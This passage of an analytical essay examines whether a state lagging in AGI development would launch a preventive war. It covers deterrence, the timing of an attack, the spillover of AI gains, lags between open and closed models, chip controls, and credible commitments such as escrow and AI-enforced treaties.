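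B could escape this only by destroying nearly all of A's nuclear weapons at once or stopping nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and B could never rehearse it realistically. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the plan would work only 37 percent of the time, though B could improve those odds by duplicating steps. A could make the task harder by using decoys, moving its launchers at random, or hiding bombs in B's country in advance. B might disable A's communications with a cyberattack, but only temporarily, so it would then have to bomb A's weapons or overthrow its government.

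Fearon allows for one exception, an AI that could control people's minds. He also worries that if AGI made nuclear forces less secure, the steps states took to protect them could themselves be dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare superintelligence to a god. They also suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives A's leaders no way to estimate the threat. Fearon would reply that if AI can do literally anything, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, including at home. He regards this as a reason not to start from that premise.

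Fearon's argument seems strongest if A has a few years to adjust its forces, and weaker if B's advantage appears within months. It is also about territory and government, so while A's missiles could stop B from occupying A, they couldn't make B share its medicines or markets. They would keep A's share of the future from falling to nothing, but wouldn't make it large. B's missiles would also protect B from A. If he is right, A has less to gain from a preventive war and less chance of winning one.

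A's leaders may not agree with him, and Karl Mueller, in the same collection, makes the point about AGI that Levy made about decline: leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. He adds that a motive isn't enough for war, because leaders must also conclude that using force would work. (He mentions a preventive attack by the leader as well, to preserve its advantage.)

### Attack now, later or never

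A's generals say that A could probably win this year but not in five years. This can quickly turn into now-or-never reasoning, which compares attacking today with never attacking and leaves out the option of waiting and attacking later if B's programme turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose that A would lose 100 if B came to dominate it, and would lose 20 by attacking B, whenever it attacked. An attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping B this year and a 30 percent chance next year. Nobody knows yet whether B's programme will lead to domination, but A will find out within a year.

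| Chance that the threat is real | Never attack | Attack now | Wait, and attack only if the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | −20 | −28 | −18 |
| 35 percent | −35 | −34 | −31.5 |
| 50 percent | −50 | −40 | −45 |

In the middle row, attacking now is better than never attacking, but waiting is better still. A should attack now only if it thinks the threat is more than 40 percent likely to be real. If the window were closing more slowly, so that an attack next year still had a 50 percent chance of success, A would need to be at least two-thirds sure. If the window closed completely within a year, 33 percent would be enough.

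Political scientists have studied this choice mostly in connection with nuclear weapons. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe find that a state is more likely to go to war over a rival's new weapon when the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and lasting. Their *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that has an unclear view of a rival's nuclear programme. The state has reason to hold back while the programme seems far from success and to attack when it seems close.

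Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, add that the rival chooses whether to arm. If it knew that its enemy would detect an arms programme and attack, it would have little reason to start one. War becomes possible when the rival might be able to hide a programme, and the attacker may then strike a country that has none. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Few countries need nuclear weapons to get rich, but B wants AGI for its economy, so A would need a very convincing threat of war to make B give it up. A would also struggle to tell a dangerous AI programme from a commercial one. Waiting is useful only if clear evidence arrives while A can still act on it, and an intelligence explosion might leave A very little time to do so.

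In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would have taken a much riskier course. A government that feared being rushed like this might prefer to attack early, on poor evidence. Fast progress therefore reduces the value of waiting without making the threat any more certain.

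### What a strike buys

So far, a successful attack has meant that B never dominates A. But bombing a few data centres might only delay B. Suppose that B's lead would be permanent and cost A 50 times Y, and that a strike postpones it by two years. A avoids two years of loss, worth about 2Y, but still loses the other 48Y. In general, a strike that delays B by m years spares A about m years of loss, so the permanence of B's lead hardly increases the value of a delay.

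A delay is worth more if A can use it to catch up. If two extra years raised A's chance of reaching AGI at the same time as B from 20 to 50 percent, the delay would save A about 15Y on average. This only works if the war slows A's laboratories less than B's, and B would certainly try to slow A's just as much.

A could also strike again whenever B recovers. At a 2 percent discount rate, a strike every two years forever costs about 25 times as much as a single one. If each cost A twice the value of the strait, the total would be about 50 times its value. The strikes would probably also work less well each time. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this could do more than slow AI down, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on large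 data centres in known places. Eventually, B could train advanced AI without such centres.

To remove the threat for good, A would have to occupy B, disarm it and keep inspectors there, or establish a monopoly on advanced AI and forbid everyone else to develop it. Each would require a far larger war than a raid on data centres, or an AI lead that A doesn't have. A larger war would also destroy more of the future, and B would be more likely to use its nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. A would therefore gain the least from the attacks it could most easily carry out, and would be most likely to lose a larger war or regret winning it.

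### Germany in 1914

The best-known case of now-or-never reasoning is Germany's decision to risk a war in 1914. Russia had a much larger population than Germany, and its industry was growing quickly. French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border faster. In 1914 the Russian government approved a plan to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise, so German generals expected the plan to stop working within a few years.

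Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, called for war "the sooner the better" in December 1912. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Jagow wrote this down only later. According to the diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor said in July 1914 that the future belonged to Russia. Historians disagree about whether Riezler rewrote those entries after the war.

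Scholars also disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia's growing power mattered in 1914. Dale Copeland, whom Rendall and colleagues cite on preventive war, argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that German leaders deliberately brought about a major war because they expected Russia to overtake them. Fritz Fischer, whose work in the 1960s started the modern debate, thought they wanted to expand and had to defeat their rivals before the rivals grew strong enough to prevent it. Others believe that Bethmann Hollweg hoped for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger war without wanting one. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility across all the great powers.

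These accounts are hard to separate because they predict many of the same statements. A general who wants to conquer territory and a general who fears Russia will both say that war is better now than later. Germans who wanted to present their country as the victim also had reason to talk of a Russian threat. Still, the generals' belief that time was against them is well documented, and it helps to explain why so few people in Berlin argued for waiting. It seems more doubtful that this belief would have caused a war without the crisis that followed the assassination in Sarajevo.

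Nobody can know whether Russia would have become as strong as the generals expected. In July 1914 workers were on strike across St Petersburg, and a revolution might have come without a war. Germany did defeat Russia, and the treaty of March 1918 took Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces out of Russian control. But Germany lost the war in the west, and the treaty was void within about eight months. By the 1940s, the Soviet Union was strong enough to destroy the German army.

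## Whether the leader could capture and keep the gains

Even if B's lead were permanent, A would lose only the gains that B could keep for itself. If B's AI designed a cancer drug and A's hospitals could buy it for little more than it cost to make, A's patients would get most of the benefit. Economists call the ability to keep an invention's value appropriability, and the benefits that reach others spillover. Spillover raises s, the share of the future that A expects in peace. Much of it comes from trade, imitation and theft, so A could receive it without B's goodwill.

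### What inventors have kept in the past

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American businesses kept only a "minuscule fraction" of the value of new technology as profit between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the benefit went to consumers. A blog post, Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), gives his figure as 2.2 percent of the total surplus, which is the value of the innovations to society minus the cost of producing them. Nordhaus suggested that innovators might accept so little because they are too optimistic. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that investors in the internet boom may also have overestimated how much companies could keep.

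A country can keep much of an invention's value even if the company that made it keeps very little. Suppose an invention is worth 100, its maker keeps 2.2, and customers get the rest. If 40 percent of the customers live in the maker's country, that country gets about 41. If 70 percent live in the country or its allies, the alliance gets about 71, which leaves about 29 for everyone outside it. So who can buy from B's companies matters more to A's leaders than how much those companies earn.

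Nordhaus's average also comes from an economy in which companies had competitors. Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with machines that Germany already has. If one company controlled the best AI, it could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but the German manufacturers might keep most of it if several companies competed.

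AI revenue goes to a small number of companies, but it is a poor guide to who benefits. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. If a German manufacturer pays an American company $1 million for AI and saves $5 million, most of the gain is German even though the revenue is American. Some benefits produce no revenue at all. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. To estimate s, A would need to know how many of its people will use AI and how much they will gain from it.

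### Spillover in the attack rule

In the earlier example, where A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of the future, A never attacks if s is above 54 percent. If s is 53 percent, A attacks only if F exceeds 240. If s is 5 percent, A attacks if F exceeds 4.9.

Let φ (phi) be the share of the future that the leading country keeps for itself, with the rest split equally between the two countries. If B leads, A's share in peace is (1−φ)/2. If each country has half of the customers, Nordhaus's figure corresponds to a φ of 2.2 percent.

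| Share the leader keeps (φ) | A's share in peace | A attacks once F passes, if the victor takes everything | A attacks once F passes, if gains spill over after a war too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 percent | 49 percent | 47 | Never |
| 10 percent | 45 percent | 27 | 267 |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| 90 percent | 5 percent | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The third column follows the original rule, in which the winner of a war gets the whole surviving future. That is hard to believe when gains spill over easily. If B can't keep AI's benefits from A, then A probably couldn't keep them from B after winning. In the last column, therefore, the winner gets (1+φ)/2 of what the war leaves and the loser gets (1−φ)/2. With a 60 percent chance of winning, A can expect 0.9(0.5 + 0.1φ) of the future from war, so it attacks when

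F(0.59φ − 0.05) > 2.4

If the leader keeps less than about 8.5 percent of the gains, the bracket is negative and A never attacks, because spillover makes peace better for A and victory less valuable.

A state with many customers has even less reason to fight. If φ were 2.2 percent and A had three fifths of the two countries' customers, A's share in peace would be about 59 percent, so it would keep the peace even if a victor could take everything.

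### How far followers trail

A could benefit most quickly if somebody gave away a model nearly as good as B's. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished model, so anyone with enough computing power can run, copy and change it. Customers can use closed models only through the developer's service. The time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally good open one is a rough measure of how fast AI spreads.

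Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It was six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

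Other measures of general ability give similar results. Mozilla, which favours open models, used data on the length of tasks that AI can complete and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out a month before. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so an average over several months is more reliable than a single reading.

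The gap seems larger in hacking, which matters more to a government thinking about war. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. During most of 2025, it had measured gaps of six to ten months.

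AISI doesn't claim that open models will keep up with the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The American government's testing body, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, puts the hacking gap for GLM-5.2's successor at six to seven months in October 2026. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, although Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

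Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Cloutier and colleagues think recent open models can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If customers switch to open models, the leading companies will keep less of the value they create.

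These lags are good evidence that AI companies currently struggle to keep an advantage to themselves. They are weaker evidence about AGI because new open models appear only if someone publishes them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, but a government that believed AGI would decide a war might impose one.

A given lag also leaves the follower further behind when growth is faster. Suppose A and B would be equally rich with the same AI, but A always uses the AI that B had some months earlier. If output doubles every year, a four-month lag leaves A with 79 percent of B's output, or 44 percent of their combined output. The next table applies the original rule, in which the victor takes everything, to shares like these.

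| A's lag | A's share if output doubles yearly | A attacks once F passes | A's share if output doubles every two months | A attacks once F passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 44 percent | 25 | 20 percent | 7.1 |
| 6 months | 41 percent | 19 | 11 percent | 5.6 |
| 9 months | 37 percent | 14 | 4 percent | 4.8 |

At the slower speed, more than doubling the lag reduces A's share by only seven percentage points. At the faster speed, a four-month lag is worse for A than a nine-month lag at the slower speed.

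### Chips and allies

A free model is of little use without chips to run it on. After AGI, the number of chips in a country would determine how much work its AI systems could do, including research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms make the same computing power about three times as effective each year, and improvements made after the main training add roughly another threefold gain. If these estimates are right, about two fifths of the progress, counted in doublings, comes from more hardware and three fifths from better methods. A can copy or steal the methods, but it has to buy or build the hardware.

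That makes chips the easiest part of AI to withhold. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how the United States tightened its rules in 2026 on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Huawei's coming chip offers 2 petaflops of computing speed, while Nvidia's newest offers 50 when running models. American companies have also made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models, which had been three to six months behind, could fall up to nine months behind. Raschka's later figure of about three months does not support this forecast so far, but chip restrictions would probably take longer to affect finished models.

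Controls on chips work only while the target can't make good ones itself and every country that supplies an essential part cooperates. Davidson notes that no country could make advanced chips alone without losing a lot of output at first, so an alliance is better placed to keep AI's gains than any one of its members. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to spread data centres and chip production among themselves so that none gains too much power. This would help A if it belonged to that group but would do little for a rival outside it.

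The attack rule implies that shutting A out raises B's risk of being attacked. Suppose controls cut A's expected share from 44 to 20 percent. A would then attack once F passed 7.1 instead of 25. If the same controls also weakened A's forces and lowered its chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent, A would attack once F passed 16. Because 16 is still below 25, controls in this example make war more likely even though they weaken A.

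Hardware would matter even more if AI sped up its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI did most of the research, a country with most of the chips would have most of the world's researchers. But this would concentrate the gains only if research depends mainly on thinking and the leader can keep other countries from using its discoveries without repeating the work.

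### Could one country outgrow everybody else?

Davidson argues that the leader's economy could grow far larger than any other. He assumes that growth keeps accelerating after AGI, so that larger economies grow faster. He also examines several objections, each of which adds a condition to his argument.

Countries that trade with each other grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

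The leader would also temporarily lose income if trade ended suddenly. Davidson imagines that every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. A leader that started with over half of the total would still have over half, and if its output then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation, in which the leader never becomes poorer in absolute terms, is more plausible.

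The condition he doubts most is that the leader can stop others from copying its technology. The leader's own companies would compete to sell abroad, and a rival could take apart any chip or robot it managed to buy. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, was enough to make similar systems easier to build. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so companies would probably use American AI to build the first self-replicating robots in other countries, where each generation of robots would build the next.

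If anyone outgrows the world, Davidson thinks it will most likely be an American-led alliance that extends today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also try, since it could overrule companies that wanted to sell abroad. He calls the whole analysis speculative.

An alliance might hesitate to outgrow others, because some of its own members could later be outgrown in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or AI-enforced commitments could overcome this fear.

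Davidson also considers a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thought such speed unlikely immediately after AGI, though he later considered it more plausible after a rapid improvement in AI software. A government that noticed in time would have strong reasons to stop the company.

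His argument about space would apply to a leader whose advantage was going to fade. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country made up 90 percent of the world economy for a while and used that time to claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would keep them after other countries caught up in technology. This would require much better space travel and rivals who didn't interfere.

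These conditions mean that a very low s requires several developments in B's favor, most of which A could watch for. B would have to produce nearly half of world output, alone or with allies, and forbid its companies to sell their best technology.

Reaching AGI first may not even make B the biggest beneficiary. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the gains would arrive over many years, as people put AI to use, and that accidents and misuse would reduce them. A country that adopted AI later but managed the damage better could overtake the first adopter. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 10 a year, but accidents cancel 4 of B's and only 2 of A's. If A starts two years after B, its total gains match B's by the end of the eighth year. This assumes constant yearly benefits, and in an accelerating economy the two lost years would matter far more.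 Jackson's argument fits a world of frequent but limited accidents, and he doesn't claim that it covers extreme outcomes.

### Taking the gains by force

A war could also be an attempt to take B's wealth. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society, based on Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Many people think this no longer works, because nationalism makes a modern population expensive to hold down and unwilling to produce for its conqueror. Liberman thinks modern societies are especially vulnerable to coercion, and that an occupier who controls both the guns and the food can make people collaborate. In the Ruhr, German workers refused to cooperate with the French and Belgian occupiers in 1923, but the German government called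 off the resistance within nine months.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks answered that the most advanced economies had changed since those occupations. Companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader would capture only some of the stages. Innovation also depends on people exchanging ideas freely, which the controls that keep an occupied population quiet would discourage. Liberman's cases support his claim about coal and steel well, but all of them predate the economy that Brooks describes. Brooks's claim is plausible but untested, because no country with an economy like today's South Korea's has been occupied.

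Liberman measures the value of conquest by its cumulativity, which is 100 percent if the conqueror can draw on captured resources as fully as on its own and 50 percent if it can draw on them half as fully. Suppose A and B would each produce half of the post-AI future, and A would keep its own half in peace. If A had a 60 percent chance of winning and war destroyed a tenth of the future, A would gain by attacking only if cumulativity were above 85 percent, which seems very unlikely. But if A expected B to push its share down to a tenth, it would attack once F passed 14 even if it could take nothing from B, because victory would protect A's own half. Low cumulativity is therefore a strong reason against a war of plunder but a weaker one against a preventive war.

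Advanced AI might remove some of the obstacles that Brooks identified. Neither he nor Liberman wrote about machines that replace workers, so this is an inference from their arguments. An automated factory has no workers to go on strike, and captured AI systems might go on inventing things under occupation. AI could also make it easier to monitor and control an occupied population. If A captured B's chips, power stations, robots and models intact, B might be as easy to exploit as an oilfield.

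A probably wouldn't capture B's AI systems intact. As soon as A's troops crossed the border, B could erase its models or lock them with keys kept elsewhere. It could also design its AI systems to refuse to work for an occupier. A would still need replacement chips from factories in other countries, which might refuse to supply it. Willing workers would matter less than they do now, but A would need the cooperation of B's suppliers and the few engineers who held the keys.

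If A could get a working copy of B's model, it could usually steal one, with far smaller losses than an invasion would bring. A can't copy the chip plants, data centres and power stations, which are also what a war would be most likely to destroy.

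## Whether promises to share the gains would be believed

B doesn't have to leave A waiting for cheap drugs and copied models. It could offer A a share of the AI wealth directly. Rearranging the attack rule gives the smallest share that would satisfy A if B also conceded the strait:

s = q(1−k) − [(1−q)v + c] / F

In the first worked example, with k at 0.1, A needs a share of 30 percent when F is 10 and about 52 percent when F is 100. As F grows, this share approaches q(1−k), or 54 percent, at which A never attacks.

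B can afford this. If war would also cost B 2, peace saves the two countries a total of 5 when F is 10 and 14 when F is 100. If A values extra wealth less as it grows richer, a far smaller share would be enough.

Commitment is again the problem, because B would hand over A's share only after A had lost its chance to attack. Suppose B promises A 60 percent of the future, and A expects 10 percent if B breaks its word. When F is 100, A should accept only if it is at least 83 percent sure that B will keep the promise. The table also shows what happens if A already holds a larger share that B can't take back.

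| F | Share A needs on average | Trust needed if A gets at least 10 percent regardless | At least 20 percent | At least 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 percent | 40 percent | 25 percent | None |
| 20 | 42 percent | 64 percent | 55 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 | 52 percent | 83 percent | 79 percent | 58 percent |

The richer the future, the more A has to trust the same promise. B also has more reason to break it, since cutting A's share from 60 to 10 percent gains B 5 when F is 10 and 50 when F is 100. Secure holdings can replace trust, but they have to be large when F is 100.

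### A promise not to trample

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest study a more modest promise, that a dominant United States would not "trample" its adversaries, meaning it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival. A restrained United States would leave its adversaries independent but could still keep most of the new wealth. In the table above, restraint would secure A's minimum share but would not guarantee the promised 60 percent.

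Their model implies that an adversary keeps the peace if

chance that the leader tramples it ≤ cost of a preventive war / loss if the leader does

If a war would cost the adversary 2 and trampling would cost it 10, it can tolerate a 20 percent chance. If a richer future raises the second loss to 100 and the war still costs 2, it can tolerate only 2 percent. (If the war also destroyed a tenth of what the adversary stood to lose, the limit would never fall below 10 percent.)

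Patell and Guest point out that a country's behaviour today is a poor guide to how it would act with overwhelming power. Costs that seem large now might look trivial to a much richer country. Its leaders might also be replaced, or change their minds once dominance came within reach.

Many gestures of goodwill would therefore reveal nothing. If the United States secretly planned to dominate everyone, it would be as willing to spend a fortune on appearing peaceful as if its intentions were peaceful, because it would have even more to gain from avoiding a war until it was ready. A promise is reassuring only if breaking it brings a penalty that a government keeping its word would not face, and that exceeds what the government would gain by breaking it. A public pledge puts a country's reputation at risk, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise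 to an adversary. A dominant country would also have less need of other countries' good opinion.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it trampled an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But if dominance were worth 30 percent of the value of the future, F, chips worth 10 would deter the United States only while F was below about 33. Patell and Guest suggest the deposit could grow with the economy. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the adversary at the same time.

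The United States could also try to make trampling impossible by training its AI systems to refuse to help, building weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or installing a switch that would cut the power to its military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a similar automatic penalty, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. An adversary would also have to check that there were no secret systems without these limits, and even an AI that did only civilian research might discover something with military uses. Patell and Guest call the weapons, the switch and escrow speculative, and think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today.

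The measures they consider practical now are weaker. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train AI to follow, or give Congress more control over first strikes. The wording of a law on first strikes would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a quick attack by machines. Some of these measures could also backfire by suggesting that the United States expected to have new weapons soon.

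Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to prove its restraint to adversaries who were sure that it would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. They think real adversaries would be less certain. Suppose country A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that its rival B would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that B would then use it against A. A's overall risk is 12.5 percent. If A will tolerate a risk of only 10 percent, it attacks. But if officials and pledges persuade A that a dominant B would use its advantage against A only 20 percent of the time, the overall risk falls to 5 percent and A does not attack.

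Now suppose A is sure that B will gain the advantage. The same reassurance reduces the chance from 50 to 20 percent, but A still attacks. An adversary that expects to catch up is easier to reassure, because its rival's restraint has to last only until it catches up. This is a good argument for offering reassurance, but A's doubts about whether B will gain the advantage might disappear as B's AI improved, and the reassurance would then fail just when A had most reason to attack.

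### What B could hand over early

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for countries to share AI's benefits: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money from AI profits or taxes. The earlier *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that states also share decisions, by developing advanced AI together under a treaty. The treaty would give countries that might otherwise fall behind some influence over the technology and a share of its benefits.

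For A, it matters how easily B could take these things back.

| What A receives | How B could take it back | What B risks by giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | Stop paying | A spends the money on arms |
| Access through an online service | Switch off the service | Very little |
| A copy of a model | It can't, but the copy becomes outdated | A adapts the model for military use |
| Chips on A's territory | Bomb them, or refuse to sell replacements | A trains rival AI systems |
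| Votes in a joint project | Leave the project or seize it | B can no longer act alone |

The gifts that B would find hardest to take back would also strengthen A most. Chips or votes are therefore much better evidence of good faith than a promise of payments in ten years, but B is reluctant to hand them over because doing so would reduce the lead it hoped to keep.

B also needs to know that A won't accept the gift and attack anyway. In the first worked example, when F is 100 and k is 0.1, war is worth 52.6 to A and peace 31. If B hands over 20 in cash, war is worth 72.6 and peace 51, so A still attacks. To prevent war, the gift must be something A would lose by attacking, but A can't rely on it if B can cancel it at will. A third country could hold the assets and pay out the proceeds as long as both sides kept the peace, if both trusted it and neither could overpower it.

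Most sharing proposals aren't designed for a rival like A. Dennis and colleagues discuss poorer countries at length, and few of those could threaten a leader in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing as a way to persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI to join a treaty. It also describes a plan in which an international body would certify states that met safety standards, and certified states would restrict their AI trade with uncertified states. A's government might well see this plan as a threat.

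*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) comes closer to A's problem. It suggests, more speculatively, that an international organisation with its own powerful AI could make falling behind less dangerous. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can spread dangerous capabilities and that powerful states may use it to pressure weaker ones. If A's hospitals and power grid ran on B's models, B could threaten to switch the models off unless A made concessions.

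### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A deal is easier to reach while both sides are unsure who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China each controlling 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units, and the loser will be left with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If they value every doubling equally, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both are far better off with the deal. Both would prefer an even split unless one had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

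The gain comes from their dislike of risk. To a risk-neutral government, the gamble is worth about 5,000 units, so it gains nothing from the deal except avoiding a war. A deal would also be less generous to a country that was already behind. If A had only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would prefer anything above about 2.5 units to the gamble, so B could get it to accept very little. A's main bargaining strength would then be its ability to attack.

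Forethought accepts that whichever country pulled ahead would have a strong reason to break an agreement to share the gains. It suggests that the two countries could grow in step, so that neither could win by cheating once, and that they could punish small violations as they occurred. Countries could monitor one another, as they did under the treaties that limited nuclear arsenals, but a government might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away. The agreement could instead last for a fixed period, with a review like the one the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed after 30 years, but then both countries might race for a stronger position before the new negotiations.

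### Letting AI enforce the promise

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI might make promises between countries binding. Two countries with automated armies could restrict those armies to obeying a treaty and let each other check the restrictions. Neutral "treaty bots" could also enforce an agreement. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly building an AI-controlled force strong enough to punish whichever of them cheated. Each country could also install AI systems that would damage it if its government broke the deal. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, AI systems able to make firmer commitments than people might also avoid the cost of arms races and constant monitoring.

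If this worked, A would no longer need to trust B's future leaders. But A has to decide whether to attack before B's AI becomes overwhelming, and the technology for binding B might not be ready by then. B's engineers would probably understand the technology best and might know how to sabotage it. Forethought concedes that governments would find it hard to verify what each other's enforcement systems were really designed to do, but is "more hopeful than not" that such deals could work.

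According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), agreements that rely on verification alone could become unstable if states believed that a rival might suddenly abandon them. Limits built into chips could make a sudden exit harder, but Patell and Guest report an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop.

The same tools could make threats binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would also hurt the country that made the commitment. This could protect A, because B would no longer doubt that A's leaders would use their missiles after losing everything else. But a government could also commit itself to attacking unless it got what it wanted.

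Suppose the future is worth 100, and A and B each program their forces to attack unless their country gets at least 60. No division satisfies both, so they fight, even though both would have preferred an even split. If B commits first, A must accept the remaining 40 or fight. Both governments would therefore want to commit first, perhaps before testing the systems properly. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a binding agreement could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

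### What a dominant state could still do

Sceptics doubt that any of this would survive a truly decisive advantage. A state strong enough to dominate everyone could dismantle the enforcement system, seize the assets in escrow and rewrite the treaty. A's leaders could also point to Ukraine. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea 20 years later. (Ukraine didn't have operational control of the warheads, so it gave up less than a working arsenal.)

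A government may also refuse to trade its security for money. Money doesn't reduce the chance that B will dominate A, and a government that considers losing its independence worse than any war wouldn't accept payment for risking it. Few governments take such an absolute view. Japan and Germany have relied on American protection for decades and became rich without nuclear weapons of their own. But they are allies of the United States, and their trust in it grew over many years, so they are weak evidence that a rival would accept the same dependence.

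Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He still recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, as a basis for further agreements. For protection, he relies mainly on measures that don't require A to believe anything B says: each country keeps up in AI, spreads out and defends its data centres, and remains able to retaliate.

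Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that the leader never gets a chance to break all its promises at once. In early 2026 he saw little sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive moment. But he accepts that their view could change if they saw a single clear threshold approaching, and A might then have to judge B's promises within a few months.

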